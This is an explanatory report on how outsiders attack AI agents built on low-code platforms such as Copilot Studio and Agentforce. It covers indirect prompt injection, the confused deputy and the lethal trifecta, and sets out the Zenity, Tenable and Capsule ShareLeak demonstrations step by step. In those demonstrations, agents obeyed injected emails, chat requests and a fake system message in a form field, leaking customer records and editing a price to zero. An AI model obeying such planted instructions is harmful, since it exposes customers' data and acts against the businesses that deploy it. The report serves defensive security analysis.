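# Low-code and no-code AI agents and the attacks that outsiders can make on them

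## Agent-building platforms and the ways outsiders can reach an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as reading records or sending email, to complete a task. An agent-building platform is a product for assembling agents from written instructions, menus or diagrams. Examples include Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce, n8n and Langflow. The person who makes an agent on such a platform is its builder, and many builders are not programmers. OWASP, a software security foundation, calls these non-programmers citizen developers, a term it applies to both hobbyists and business users who want to do their daily work faster.

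Low-code and no-code agents read company data and act on it, which also makes them useful to outsiders. An outsider here is a third party with no legitimate authority over the agent, such as a stranger who emails it or a criminal who scans the internet for its server.

Vendors describe their platforms as no-code, meaning the builder writes no code, or low-code, meaning the builder writes only a little, such as a formula for a step that the menus do not cover. The labels are loose in practice. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview* calls the product a "graphical, low-code tool", while Microsoft's training module *Build an autonomous agent in Copilot Studio* offers practice in making a "no-code autonomous agent". A buyer can learn little about security from either label. An agent assembled from menus can hold the same permissions as one that a programmer wrote, and, as Help Net Security's *How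 AI agents are turning security inside-out* points out, it can reach finance and personnel systems without the checks that companies apply to ordinary software projects.

A hosted platform runs on the vendor's servers, while a self-hosted one runs on a server that the organisation owns or rents and must itself secure and update. n8n offers both. On its cloud service, n8n handles hosting, updates and scaling, and the customer needs no technical expertise. The self-hosted Community edition is free and has nearly all the features, but the customer must maintain it. n8n recommends self-hosting only to expert users and warns that mistakes can lead to data loss, security issues and downtime. Builders keep some responsibility even on a hosted platform. Under Microsoft's terms, for example, whoever creates an agent in Copilot Studio is solely responsible for its design.

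### The parts of an agent

The simplest agent is a model with a tool it can use. n8n's *AI Agent* describes a setup in which the builder connects a chat model and at least one tool, and the agent decides which tools to call. Business agents usually have a few more parts.

Suppose a small shop wants an agent to answer its support inbox. This is a standard pattern, and Microsoft's *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio*, a workshop for beginners, has learners create a trigger that starts an agent whenever a new email reaches a monitored inbox. The shop's agent might look like this:

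| Part | What it does | In the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Describe the job in ordinary language | Answer customers politely; look up the order if they ask about one |
| Model | Produces text and picks the next action | A language model that the platform supplies |
| Knowledge sources | Hold documents in which the agent can search for answers | The returns policy and the delivery times |
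| Connectors | Link the agent to other services, to read from them or act in them | The mailbox and the order database |
| Trigger | Starts the agent when an event occurs | A new email in the inbox |
| Account | Determines what the connectors may read and do | The shop owner's own login |

Builders may think least about the last row of the table. A connector usually works with an access token, a stored digital key that lets one service act in another without a new login. The token carries the permissions of whoever authorised it. In Copilot Studio, a tool can run on the credentials of either the builder or the person using the agent, and both options are on by default. Microsoft warns that if the tool runs on the builder's credentials, a user might retrieve information or perform actions that only the builder's account permits.

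Builders have less choice of credentials for an agent that starts by itself. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, event triggers can authenticate only as the agent's author, and every action that runs with nobody present also needs the author's credentials. If an administrator forbids the use of those credentials, agents that run in the background fail. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* mentions that the builder sees a warning about this before publishing.

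Microsoft has been relaxing this arrangement through two preview features, either of which could narrow what an agent can reach. In a notice reposted by itelio, the company set July 30, 2026 as the date for a public preview of triggers that run on an end user's credentials. Directions on Microsoft (2026) describes the other feature, Entra Agent ID, which gives each agent its own account. But a stranger who writes to the shop has no login there, so the support agent will always have to act with permissions that the stranger lacks.

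### One email, step by step

A customer writes to ask where her parcel is. On a platform of this kind, her email passes through roughly five steps:

1. The trigger registers that a new email has arrived.
2. The trigger sends the agent a message, which Microsoft calls the payload. It contains information about the event, here the sender, the subject and the body of the email, together with any instructions that the builder has attached.
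3. The platform joins the builder's general instructions, a description of the available tools and the payload into one text, and passes that text to the model.
4. The model's output names the order lookup and the customer's order number. The platform runs the lookup through the connector, with the owner's permissions, and adds the result to the text.
5. The model writes a reply, and the mail connector sends it from the shop's address.

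Now suppose a stranger sends an email that also asks about a parcel, but further down tells the agent to look up the most recent orders and include the buyers' names and addresses in its reply. The same five steps run. If the model follows the added instructions, step 4 fetches the other customers' records and step 5 sends them to the stranger, who didn't need a password or a software flaw to get them.

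This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the model, for instance in a chat window on the shop's website. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) use "indirect" only for malicious instructions inside external content, such as an email, a document or a web page, that the application later adds to the prompt. The stranger's email is therefore indirect injection. Malicious instructions in the delivery note on an order form would be too, and they could sit in the database for weeks until the agent looked up that order.

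Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user induces a model to break its safety policies. Willison (2025) complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as someone else's problem. The shop owner is responsible for her customers' addresses, even if she has little reason to care whether the model can produce a napalm recipe.

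### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a flaw that security specialists have known about for nearly 30 years and that engineers have largely solved. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C compares the two flaws and considers why engineers cannot solve prompt injection in the same way.

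Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types SQL where a name should go can make the database run it, and may be able to read or change everything stored there. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website fixes the query in advance, with gaps for values, and passes the visitor's text separately to fill a gap, so the database engine cannot interpret that text as an instruction.

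The cure works because a database handles instructions and data differently. A language model receives the builder's instructions and the stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Developers can make an attack less likely to succeed by marking the email as data, training the model to give the builder's text priority, or screening incoming mail for suspicious wording. David C thinks all these measures try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make, and that prompt injection may very possibly never be completely fixed. He advises developers to reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it could do, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high.

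Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both flaws come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. But David C considers the comparison dangerous, since people who know how to fix SQL injection will expect to find a fix for prompt injection too. Both agree that nobody can yet promise to stop these attacks.

A builder who learns of the problem may well add a rule to the agent's instructions that it must never disclose one customer's details to another. The rule is worth having, but the model receives it in the same sequence of tokens as the email. Willison notes that models do not produce the same output every time and that an attacker can phrase a malicious instruction in endlessly many ways, so the builder cannot be confident that the rule will always hold.

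An access control works outside the model. When the order database receives a request, it checks the permissions of the account behind the request and rejects the request if they are insufficient. The stranger cannot change that result by rewording the email. Microsoft describes this effect for tools that run on the user's own credentials, where the agent cannot perform an action for a user who lacks permission for it.

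Microsoft also assures builders that agents act only on their author's design and instructions. This is true in one respect, because an agent can take only the actions its builder has defined, so the shop's agent cannot delete files. But it can look up orders and send replies, and the stranger's email requires only those two actions.

### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

Security specialists have an older term for a program like the shop's agent. It is a confused deputy, a program that an attacker induces to make a request using privileges the attacker lacks. The email gets the agent to use its access to the order database on behalf of a stranger who isn't allowed to read it. A programmer can correct this fault in conventional software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends designing for the worst case, as though the attacker had direct access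 to every tool the agent can call.

He also passes on a rule of thumb, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. Applied strictly to the shop, the rule would cut the agent off from the order database whenever it reads a stranger's email. The agent then couldn't say where anyone's parcel is, which was presumably much of the reason for building it. I think most owners would agree that the rule is sound but object to losing that feature.

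Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quicker test that a builder can apply without knowing how permissions work. An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The shop's agent has all three because it can read the order database, receive email from anyone, and reply. Builders can easily overlook the reply as a route for exfiltration, which means moving data out to an attacker. The reply goes to whoever sent the email, in this case the attacker. Willison warns that even without email, a tool that loads an image from a web address or offers the user a link can also carry data out.

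Removing any one of the three breaks the combination. If the agent answered only from the published returns policy, a hostile email could still make it write nonsense, but it would have no private records to reveal. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route by which data could leave. Willison worries about people who combine tools themselves, as builders on these platforms do, because no vendor has looked at the particular combination they end up with.

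The trifecta covers only data theft. If the owner added a connector that issues refunds, a malicious email could cost the shop money without any records leaving it. The confused deputy describes that case better because it covers any permission that an attacker can get the agent to use on their behalf.

### Four routes to an agent

The stranger's email is one of four ways an outsider can reach an agent. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sort attackers by what they control, and several of their categories apply to these platforms.

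The content that the agent reads is the easiest of the four routes to try. The outsider only needs to put text somewhere the agent will later process it, such as an inbox, a web form, a shared document, or a public page. This is the only route that depends on the model treating data as instructions.

Outsiders can also reach an agent through the platform's login and permission system. The platform determines who may open an agent, who may edit it, and whose account its connectors use. If a flaw or a careless setting lets an outsider pass for an employee, the agent will serve that person as it would serve staff, even if the model does exactly what its builder intended. This could happen to the shop if its owner built a second agent for employees and left it open to anyone with the link. CISA (2026), the US government's cyber security agency, lists privilege escalation, which means gaining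 rights beyond those granted, among the risks of agents in a notice of joint guidance with five partner agencies.

An outsider can also attack the server that runs the platform. The vendor is responsible for securing a hosted platform, but an organisation that hosts its own must secure the server itself, and may have put it on the open internet and neglected its updates. The most serious flaws allow remote code execution, in which attackers run their own program on someone else's server over a network. The server may also hold the access tokens for every connector, so whoever takes over the shop's server could get into its mailbox and order database without having to trick the model.

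The fourth route is through suppliers. An agent may depend on a company that holds access tokens for its customers, and on add-ons, which are components that the builder installed but someone else wrote. If the shop installs a parcel-tracking add-on and a criminal later gains control of it, the criminal's code may run with whatever access the add-on has, even though the owner could not have noticed a problem when she installed it.

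Attackers can combine these routes. A malicious add-on can return text containing hidden instructions, so an attack through a supplier can lead to prompt injection. Someone who has taken over the server or the owner's login may be able to rewrite the agent's instructions directly, without needing prompt injection.

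## How many organisations now build agents, and who builds them

Vendors publish large figures on how widely organisations build agents, but the figures are hard to compare because vendors count different things. Some count companies that have tried a product, while others count registered agents, signed contracts or units of work.

### What the vendors count

Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI agents* (2026), a blog post of February 10, reports that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, have active low-code or no-code agents. The method is in the footnotes of *Cyber Pulse*, the Microsoft security report behind the post. Microsoft used telemetry, the usage data that its products send back, on agents from two of its tools, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder, for the last 28 days of November 2025. It counted an agent as active if it was in production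 and had either dealt with a user or run by itself at least once in those 28 days.

The source supports the claim, but a company needs little agent use to be counted. A company with 100,000 employees qualifies if one of them publishes an agent and a colleague asks it one question that month.

On its April 29 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) raised the share of Fortune 500 companies to nearly 90%. On its July call, Microsoft (2026) again reported nearly 90% of the Fortune 500, but this time it counted companies that connect their agents to business data through other Microsoft products. Because the two figures measure different things, they don't show that adoption stood still.

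The Fortune 500 is a poor place to look for the effect of tools that need no programmer, because companies of that size already employ programmers. According to *Analysing Microsoft results Q3 FY25*, a note by the IT services company Advania, Microsoft reported in spring 2025 that more than 230,000 organisations had used Copilot Studio. This figure is a year older but more useful, because it covers far more than the few hundred companies in the headline, and many of them must be much smaller. However, the note suggests that many of the agents were first attempts, with names like "MyFirstAgent1", and the count is cumulative, so it includes organisations that tried the product once and gave up.

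Microsoft's newest counts are of agents in Agent 365, its product for registering and controlling an organisation's agents. In July it held nearly 40 million agents from tens of thousands of companies. Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom* reports that the total had passed 50 million by the October results, up 30% in a quarter. If "tens of thousands" means fewer than 100,000, the July figures give an average of at least roughly 400 agents per company. That is believable for a big firm such as Levi Strauss, which is bringing more than 1,000 agents onto one Microsoft platform. The 50 million is not a count of low-code agents or of agents in use, because Agent 365 also accepts agents that programmers wrote with open-source frameworks or other vendors' systems, and companies can register agents that nobody uses.

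Salesforce reported in its *FY26 Q2 Earnings* (2025) that it had signed more than 12,500 deals since it launched Agentforce, of which more than 6,000 were paid. CIO Dive, a trade publication, described the 6,000 as paying customers, twice as many as six months before. A customer can sign more than one deal, so the number of paid deals may be higher than the number of paying customers. A signed deal also does not prove that an agent went live.

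In December 2026, Salesforce (2026) reported that its platform had delivered 15.2 billion "Agentic Work Units" to date, 7.2 billion of them in the quarter to October 31. This suggests very fast growth, though some of the increase may come from a wider definition, since the count now includes two more agent products, Fin and Qualified. The highlights of the release do not give the number of Agentforce customers or deals, and work units do not show how many there are, because a few heavy users could account for most of the units.

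These vendors all count activity on their own services. For self-hosted platforms, researchers can count the servers visible from the open internet, but those counts belong in the discussion of attacks on those servers.

### Surveys and the people who build

In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, against 27% a year earlier. Microsoft's figure for the Fortune 500, whose members are all well above that revenue line, is nearly 90%. The samples differ, but the more important difference is probably that Microsoft counts any company where an agent ran once in four weeks, while McKinsey counts only those scaling agents. Many large companies seem to have an agent running somewhere, but far fewer have made agents a regular part of the business.

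There is less evidence on who the builders are. Microsoft says that employees in various positions, not only technical ones, now build agents, but it gives no breakdown by job. In its breakdown by industry, software and technology companies account for 16% of active agents, manufacturing for 13%, financial services for 11% and retail for 9%. By region, 42% are in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and 29% in the United States. So most of these agents are used outside the software industry, though a bank's own programmers, for example, may still have built its agents.

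Advania also repeats a figure of 56 million monthly users in early 2025 for Power Platform, Microsoft's wider family of low-code products. That figure may include employees who only use apps that a colleague made. In TechNewsWorld's *The Real Attack Surface Isn’t Code Anymore*, Yair Finzi writes that citizen developers outnumber traditional software developers by an order of magnitude. He cites no source, and he runs Nokod Security, which sells protection for no-code software.

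### What changes when an employee builds the agent

Suppose a marketing employee builds an agent to handle registrations for a trade fair. When a visitor fills in a public form, the agent uses the employee's login to look the visitor up in the customer database, then sends a reply. The employee tests the agent for an afternoon and publishes it.

The company's programmers would normally have stored the code for such an agent in a shared repository, where a colleague could read it and automated scanners could check it for known flaws. The marketing employee's agent goes through none of this. Finzi points out that scanners would be little help anyway, because no-code automations rarely produce code that a scanner can parse. Help Net Security adds that one check before launch would not be enough, because a small change to the instructions can alter what an agent does as much as a change of code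 would, and an agent can gain new abilities without anyone redeploying it.

The company may also have no record that the agent exists. Finzi describes a global enterprise that expected to find a couple of hundred workflows built by business users and found more than 3,000. At another company, a finance employee with no engineering background had made over 150 automations. At a third, a workflow was quietly forwarding an employee's work email to a private Gmail account. These are anecdotes from someone who sells the remedy, though Finzi insists they are not anecdotes. He names none of the companies and doesn't say how many others his firm looked at. The examples also concern automations in general, many of which may have had no language model in them. If accurate, the first example shows that a company's own estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

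Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* reports that 29% of employees have turned to unsanctioned AI agents for work. The figure comes from an online survey of 1,725 data security leaders, which the research firm Hypothesis Group ran for Microsoft in July and August 2025. The survey didn't ask the employees themselves, and security leaders would have trouble counting agents that were deliberately kept from them. The 29% is therefore better read as a sign of how worried security departments are than as a measurement of what staff do. An employee can also use an unsanctioned agent without having built it, so the figure doesn't show how many employees build agents.

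The trade fair agent, like the shop's agent, also runs on its builder's personal login, which probably gives it access to much more than it needs to handle registrations. A programmer could make the same mistake, but a company reviewing a new application would usually ask which account it runs under. The agent's builder has probably never had to think about that.

After the fair ends, nobody takes down the form, and the agent keeps answering whoever fills it in. The agent may stop if the employee leaves and the company closes her account, but it can run for years if she moves to another department and keeps her access. Finzi reports finding workflows that still belonged to former employees, and others tied to generic service accounts (logins that belong to no particular person), with hundreds of automations on each account. When one of these workflows starts sending out data, the security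 team can't find anyone who knows whether it is supposed to. Finzi says the only option left is to switch off workflows in bulk, including ones the business needs.

An outsider can still reach a forgotten agent of this kind while its form is online. Microsoft would also count the agent as active in its telemetry for any four-week period in which a single stray entry triggered it.

### Nine scripts for office workers

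Employees who want to automate something can also ask a chatbot to write a program. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, July 2026) examined the kind of code these employees might get.

Kahn and Hastings asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini which coding tasks white-collar workers most often request. They picked three at random from the combined list: collecting product prices from a website, sending templated emails to a list of recipients, and sorting new files into folders. For each task, all three models received the same prompt and wrote one Python script, making nine in total. The researchers ran each prompt only once because they assumed a non-expert would use the first version that worked. All nine scripts did their job, so a user would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

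Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then reviewed the scripts for security flaws and found some in every one. After merging duplicates, it had 17 kinds of flaw, nine of which appeared in code from all three models. The price collector, for instance, would fetch any web address it was given, which might include ones inside the company's network. In the email script, text in a recipient's row of the spreadsheet could change the outgoing message or redirect it. Kahn and Hastings conclude that the risk comes from the type of task and that no model was noticeably safer than the others.

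The finding that every script had flaws is weaker than it sounds. The prompt told Claude Code to review each script for common vulnerabilities and list no more than five. It listed five every time, 45 in all. A reviewer with those instructions might well list five flaws in a professional's script too, and the study had no such script for comparison. Nobody confirmed the reported flaws by hand or tried to exploit them. Their severity on the CVSS scale ranges from 9.3 out of 10, for the network flaw, to 4.8, for leftover code that never runs. The researchers also assumed that the attacker already has an ordinary user's access to the company's systems, which most outsiders lack. The prompts were rather technical for non-experts, since they named Python libraries and asked for a "CSS selector".

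Kahn and Hastings cite better evidence for the broader finding that models often write insecure code. In a much larger test, Tihanyi and colleagues used formal verification, a mathematical method of checking programs, and found vulnerabilities in more than 62% of C programs from nine models.

Neither study tested a no-code agent. A script contains no language model that decides what to do next, so an attacker cannot redirect it by writing instructions in an email. Someone building a no-code agent also does not write the code for fetching web pages or moving files, because the vendor has already written it. Here, the nine scripts mainly illustrate what an employee might use if the company had no agent-building platform.

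### Do more builders mean more risk?

The risk of attacks by outsiders depends only partly on the number of agents, so 50 million agents do not necessarily amount to a crisis. Each agent adds risk roughly equal to the chance that an outsider can reach it, times the chance that an attack then succeeds, times the damage that its permissions allow. A thousand agents that answer staff questions from the employee handbook add very little, because strangers cannot write to them and the handbook is hardly secret. The single agent behind the trade fair form may add more risk than all of them together.

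The vendors' counts don't help much in estimating how many agents outsiders can reach. Microsoft's definition of an active agent covers both agents that respond to users and agents that run by themselves, but its published totals combine the two. Even separate totals would not show whether the users were employees or members of the public. Similarly, the figure of 3,000 workflows for Finzi doesn't show how many accept text from outside the company. If only ten do, a security team should begin with those ten.

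Having more builders probably raises the risk indirectly. It becomes more likely that one of them will combine private data, strangers' messages and a way of replying in one agent without noticing. Reviewers also have less time for each agent and more trouble picking out the dangerous ones. But an organisation could double its agents and still reduce its exposure if it dealt with the few that face the public.

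A hosted platform is also arguably safer than improvised code. The email script in the study was designed to read the mail account's login details from a plain file stored alongside it. A connector on a hosted platform can instead use an access token kept in the vendor's storage, so the employee never has to handle a password. If somebody finds a flaw in the connector, the vendor can fix it once for every customer, whereas a faulty script has to be fixed on each laptop that has a copy. Agents on a platform are also easier for the company to monitor. Microsoft can count the agents that ran only once in a month because they run on its servers, but nobody can do that for scripts on laptops.

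However, Finzi warns that an agent may gain access to entire database tables because nobody changed a default setting, and that builders sometimes put credentials directly into a workflow. A flaw in the platform can expose many customers at once. A stranger's text can also change what the agent does, a weakness the script doesn't have. Kahn and Hastings did not give the same three tasks to a no-code platform, so their results cannot show which choice is safer.

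Whether an agent makes the company less secure depends largely on what the employee would have done otherwise. A hosted agent with narrow permissions could well be safer than a script written by a chatbot and run from the marketing employee's laptop, with her password in a text file. But if she would have answered the registrations by hand, the agent gives strangers a new way into the customer database.

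## Microsoft Copilot Studio: agents that answer customers and email

In 2025, three security companies showed that outsiders could misuse agents built in Copilot Studio. Zenity sent its attack by email, Tenable through a customer chat, and Capsule Security through a web form. All three attacks were demonstrations, and nobody has published evidence that criminals used the same methods on a real business.

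### A copy of McKinsey's customer-service agent

In late October 2024, Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. McKinsey's customers send requests to a service inbox. Without human involvement, the agent reads each request, looks at the customer's previous engagements, picks the most suitable consultant and emails that person the request with the background they need.

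In *A Copilot Studio Story*, Sharbat (2025) describes how Zenity built a simplified copy of this agent to attack. An email to the inbox from any sender triggered the copy. Its knowledge source was a file that matched each customer account to the employee responsible for it. One connector could send email, and another could fetch customer records from Salesforce, a widely used customer database from the company that also sells Agentforce. Zenity gave the copy detailed instructions and checked that it worked properly before attacking it.

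The copy had much the same parts as the shop's support agent. The shop's agent replies to whoever wrote in, while the copy was meant to email only colleagues. But the builder had not fixed the recipient's address, so the model filled it in for each email and could use one from a stranger's message.

Zenity first sent the agent two emails, disguised as corrections to its instructions, to find out what data and tools it had. After the first, the agent emailed the attacker the name of its knowledge source. After the second, it emailed a list of its tools with descriptions, including an internal search tool that Copilot Studio uses. The attacker could learn from these emails what the company calls its files and which databases its agent can reach, which an outsider would not normally know.

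Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how the attacker then stole the data with two more emails. In one, the attacker asked for the contents of the file by name, and the whole file arrived in the attacker's inbox a few seconds later. In the other, the attacker told the agent how to use its Salesforce connector, and the agent sent back dozens of full customer records, as many as would fit into one message. Zenity calls this a zero-click attack because no employee had to open, click or approve anything.

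Zenity also describes the result as the exfiltration of an entire customer database, which is more than it showed. The file had only about ten rows, and the customer records fit in a single email. Zenity says the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time, so copying a database of 50,000 customers would take about 500 emails. Somebody might notice that much traffic, though perhaps not quickly if the company relied on the agent to read the inbox.

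Zenity worked from what Microsoft had made public and did not attack McKinsey itself, although Sharbat writes as though Zenity's agent and McKinsey's were the same. A promotional video may leave out safeguards that McKinsey had in place. The demonstration is therefore evidence about Copilot Studio and a design that Microsoft was recommending to its customers, but it does not show that McKinsey leaked anything. The finding still holds up well. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), whose author admits to being instinctively suspicious of reports by security researchers, called Zenity's report "sobering reading" for anyone thinking of introducing such agents.

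Zenity submitted its report to Microsoft on February 21, 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on March 13 and issued a fix on April 24. The next day, Zenity found that its emails no longer worked. On April 28, Microsoft paid Zenity an $8,000 bounty and rated the flaw's severity "critical".

Microsoft did not explain the fix. Zenity infers from its own tests that the fix was mainly a filter, a program that blocks incoming text resembling a known prompt injection. If so, strangers could still trigger the agent, the connector could still read the customer records, and the model could still choose where to send them. Zenity warns that reworded emails would still get through, but it didn't publish one that did. This report covers tests of such filters under the defences that platforms offer.

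Zenity advises listing the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. This could perhaps work for a consulting firm, which knows its clients, but not for the shop, because most of its customers write from addresses it has never seen.

### Tenable's travel agent

A filter of this kind would have done little about the most serious result in Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), published on December 11. Tenable built an agent for customers of a fictional travel company and filled it with invented names and card details. The bookings were in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents and lists. Customers could use the agent to book a trip, get a summary, change the dates or the number of guests, and ask about extras such as a spa day.

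Tenable also gave the agent restrictive instructions, as a careful employee might. The researchers then chatted with it as customers and got three results, which had different causes:

| What the agent did | Role of prompt injection | Fault in the permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all its tools | Needed, because a plain question had failed | None |
| Showed other customers' bookings and card details | Not needed, because a plain request worked | Any customer could open any booking |
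| Cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0 | Used, though perhaps not needed | The right to edit a booking covered its price |

The researchers got the list of tools through direct prompt injection. The agent would not reveal its tools when asked directly. When the researchers worded the request as though it were part of the agent's instructions, the agent listed every action with a description.

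Tenable gave the agent SharePoint's "get item" action rather than the similarly named "get items", expecting this to limit each customer to one booking. The action fetches only one item each time it runs, but nothing limited how often the agent could run it. When the researchers asked for bookings 23 to 25, the agent ran the action for each number and put all the results in one message, including card details. Tenable stresses that the leak required no trick.

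The misleading name matters less in practice than Tenable suggests. The underlying fault is that the agent would show a booking to anyone who typed its number, and the numbers were easy to guess. Even if the agent had shown only one booking per message, the researchers could have asked for number 23, then 24, then 25. Ordinary websites have the same fault when a visitor can change the number in the address bar and see a stranger's invoice.

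SharePoint could not have caught the error, because the agent presumably looked up every booking with its builder's account, which had access to them all. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* mentions that the attack bypassed identity checks. Any such checks must have been in the agent's written instructions, so they worked only if the model applied them. The builder had also kept card details in the same records as travel dates, so the agent received both whenever it looked up either.

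The free trip came from a similar oversight. Tenable used SharePoint's "update item" action to let the agent edit bookings, so that customers could change their travel dates. But the agent could edit every field in a booking record, including the price. The researchers sent a message telling it to change the price to $0, and it did.

Tenable calls that message a prompt injection, but doesn't report whether a polite request for a free trip would have worked too. Either way, the message led the model to choose an edit that the builder had not intended, but the edit was possible only because the agent had permission to make it. If the price had been in a list that the agent could read but not change, no message could have changed it. Similarly, a filter would have done little to protect the card details, because a request for three bookings contains no hostile instructions for it to find.

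Tenable changed a number in a list but did not obtain an actual holiday. A real travel company would have to collect payment, and a person or an accounting system might notice that the total was zero. Tenable also built the faulty agent itself, so the test shows that a well-meaning builder could make these mistakes, but not how many builders do. Tenable's post ends with a link to a product for securing AI systems.

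Tenable reports no response from Microsoft and no fix. Petri blames the results on overly broad permissions and ambiguous actions. Microsoft could not have patched the permissions, because the builder chose what to put in the list and what the agent could edit. But non-specialists pick actions from a menu largely by name, and "get item" suggests a limit that does not exist. Microsoft could at least state beside the menu entry that there is no such limit. The section on defences for non-specialists presents a repaired version of this agent to show what the builder could have done.

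### ShareLeak: instructions in a web form

Capsule Security found a flaw that Microsoft did treat as its own. The flaw, which Capsule named ShareLeak, affected agents that process forms submitted through SharePoint. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), which drew on Capsule's findings before their publication, explains the attack.

An outsider typed instructions into an ordinary field of a public form, such as the comments field. When the form arrived, Copilot Studio added this text to the agent's own instructions and passed both to the model. In Capsule's test, the agent then searched the SharePoint lists it was connected to and emailed customers' names, addresses and phone numbers to the attacker.

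VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) adds that the comment contained a fake system message, the kind a platform uses to give a model its instructions. Copilot Studio passed it from the form to the model without removing or neutralising it. The attacker's text had a better chance of working than a plain request because it resembled something from the builder.

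Two safeguards failed to stop the data from leaving. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious during the test, but the email still went out. Neither VentureBeat nor CSO Online explains why the warning did not stop the agent. The other safeguard was data loss prevention, software that checks for sensitive information leaving a company. It raised no alarm because the builder had allowed the agent to send email through its Outlook connector, and the system treated this email as an authorised operation.

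Capsule found the flaw on November 24, 2025, exactly seven months after Microsoft had fixed the one Zenity reported. In both attacks, a stranger's text triggered an agent, which looked up customer records and sent them out by email. ShareLeak confirmed Zenity's prediction that blocking its emails would not end prompt injection on the platform. This does not prove that the April filter was badly made, since Capsule's attack came through a form and Microsoft may have designed the filter mainly for email.

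### Whether data still leaked after the patch

Press accounts disagree about what Microsoft's patch achieved. The news site Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, wrote that it "did not fully prevent data exfiltration". OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, goes further, claiming that attackers exploited the flaws in practice and that data leaked "despite patches". If either were right, companies that relied on the patch would still have been leaking data.

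The dates help to settle this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 24, 2025 | Capsule finds the flaw |
| December 5, 2025 | Microsoft confirms it |
| January 15, 2026 | Microsoft deploys the patch |
| January 22, 2026 | Microsoft publishes a public record of the flaw |
| April 15, 2026 | Capsule publishes its research |

In Capsule's test, the data left even though safety mechanisms flagged the request. VentureBeat does not report that any data left after the patch. The confusion seems to have started with its headline, which mentions the patch first and then adds that the data left anyway. Anyone who reads only the headline will conclude that the patch failed, but the article uses "anyway" to mean despite the safety mechanisms' warning. CSO Online's account of Capsule's findings matches this, and adds that Microsoft made the repair internally and that users don't need to do anything further.

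VentureBeat also advises companies to search their records for signs of an attack between November 24 and January 15, which suggests that the same attack no longer worked in February.

In MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws, Microsoft's entry for this flaw, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists an official fix and describes working attack code as unproven. CISA added its own assessment to the entry on January 24 and recorded no exploitation. A copy of Microsoft's advisory data in STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) also lists the flaw as not exploited.

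The OECD entry is much weaker evidence because an AI system generated its text and it appears to have mistaken a researcher's test for a real theft. The OECD also warns that the monitor does not represent its official views. Claw Times cites a source that doesn't support its claim. The available evidence indicates that ShareLeak worked before January 15, 2026, but nobody has shown that it worked afterwards.

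The patch may have removed the weakness in how Copilot Studio handled forms, or it may only have blocked the particular text that Capsule used. Neither VentureBeat nor CSO Online reports that Capsule repeated the attack with different wording after January 15. Zenity retested its own emails after Microsoft's earlier fix, but only to confirm that Microsoft had blocked them.

No attacks are known, but a victim might never have noticed one, because the stolen data would have left in an ordinary email from the company's own account without setting off an alarm. A company checking for past attacks would be safer starting from the day it first connected its agent to a public form than from November 24, the date VentureBeat suggests. Capsule found the flaw on November 24, but someone else could have found it earlier.

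### Why a CVE for prompt injection was unusual

ShareLeak is listed in the public catalogue as CVE-2026-21520. Security teams use CVE numbers to track flaws and check whether they have installed the right updates. According to VentureBeat, Capsule called Microsoft's decision to assign one to a prompt injection in an agent-building platform "highly unusual".

CVE numbers suit flaws that customers can remove by installing a vendor's update. Prompt injection doesn't fit this pattern. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, by a researcher who has attacked Microsoft's assistants, argues that no fix for it works every time. A vendor that issues a CVE for a prompt injection flaw and declares it fixed may lead customers to think the whole problem is gone.

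Customers of a hosted platform also have nothing to install. Microsoft's record lists Copilot Studio as an exclusively hosted service and gives no affected version number. For a different flaw in Copilot, Microsoft said that it had already dealt with the problem, that users needed to do nothing, and that it had issued the CVE only for transparency.

Fault is also harder to assign on an agent-building platform. Microsoft runs the service, but the customer decides which forms an agent reads and whether it can send email, so a vendor can plausibly blame a leak on bad configuration. Salesforce said much the same about PipeLeak, a similar flaw that Capsule found in Agentforce, and had not assigned it a CVE when Capsule published. Zenity's timeline for its own Copilot Studio finding includes a case number and a bounty but no CVE, even though Microsoft rated that flaw critical.

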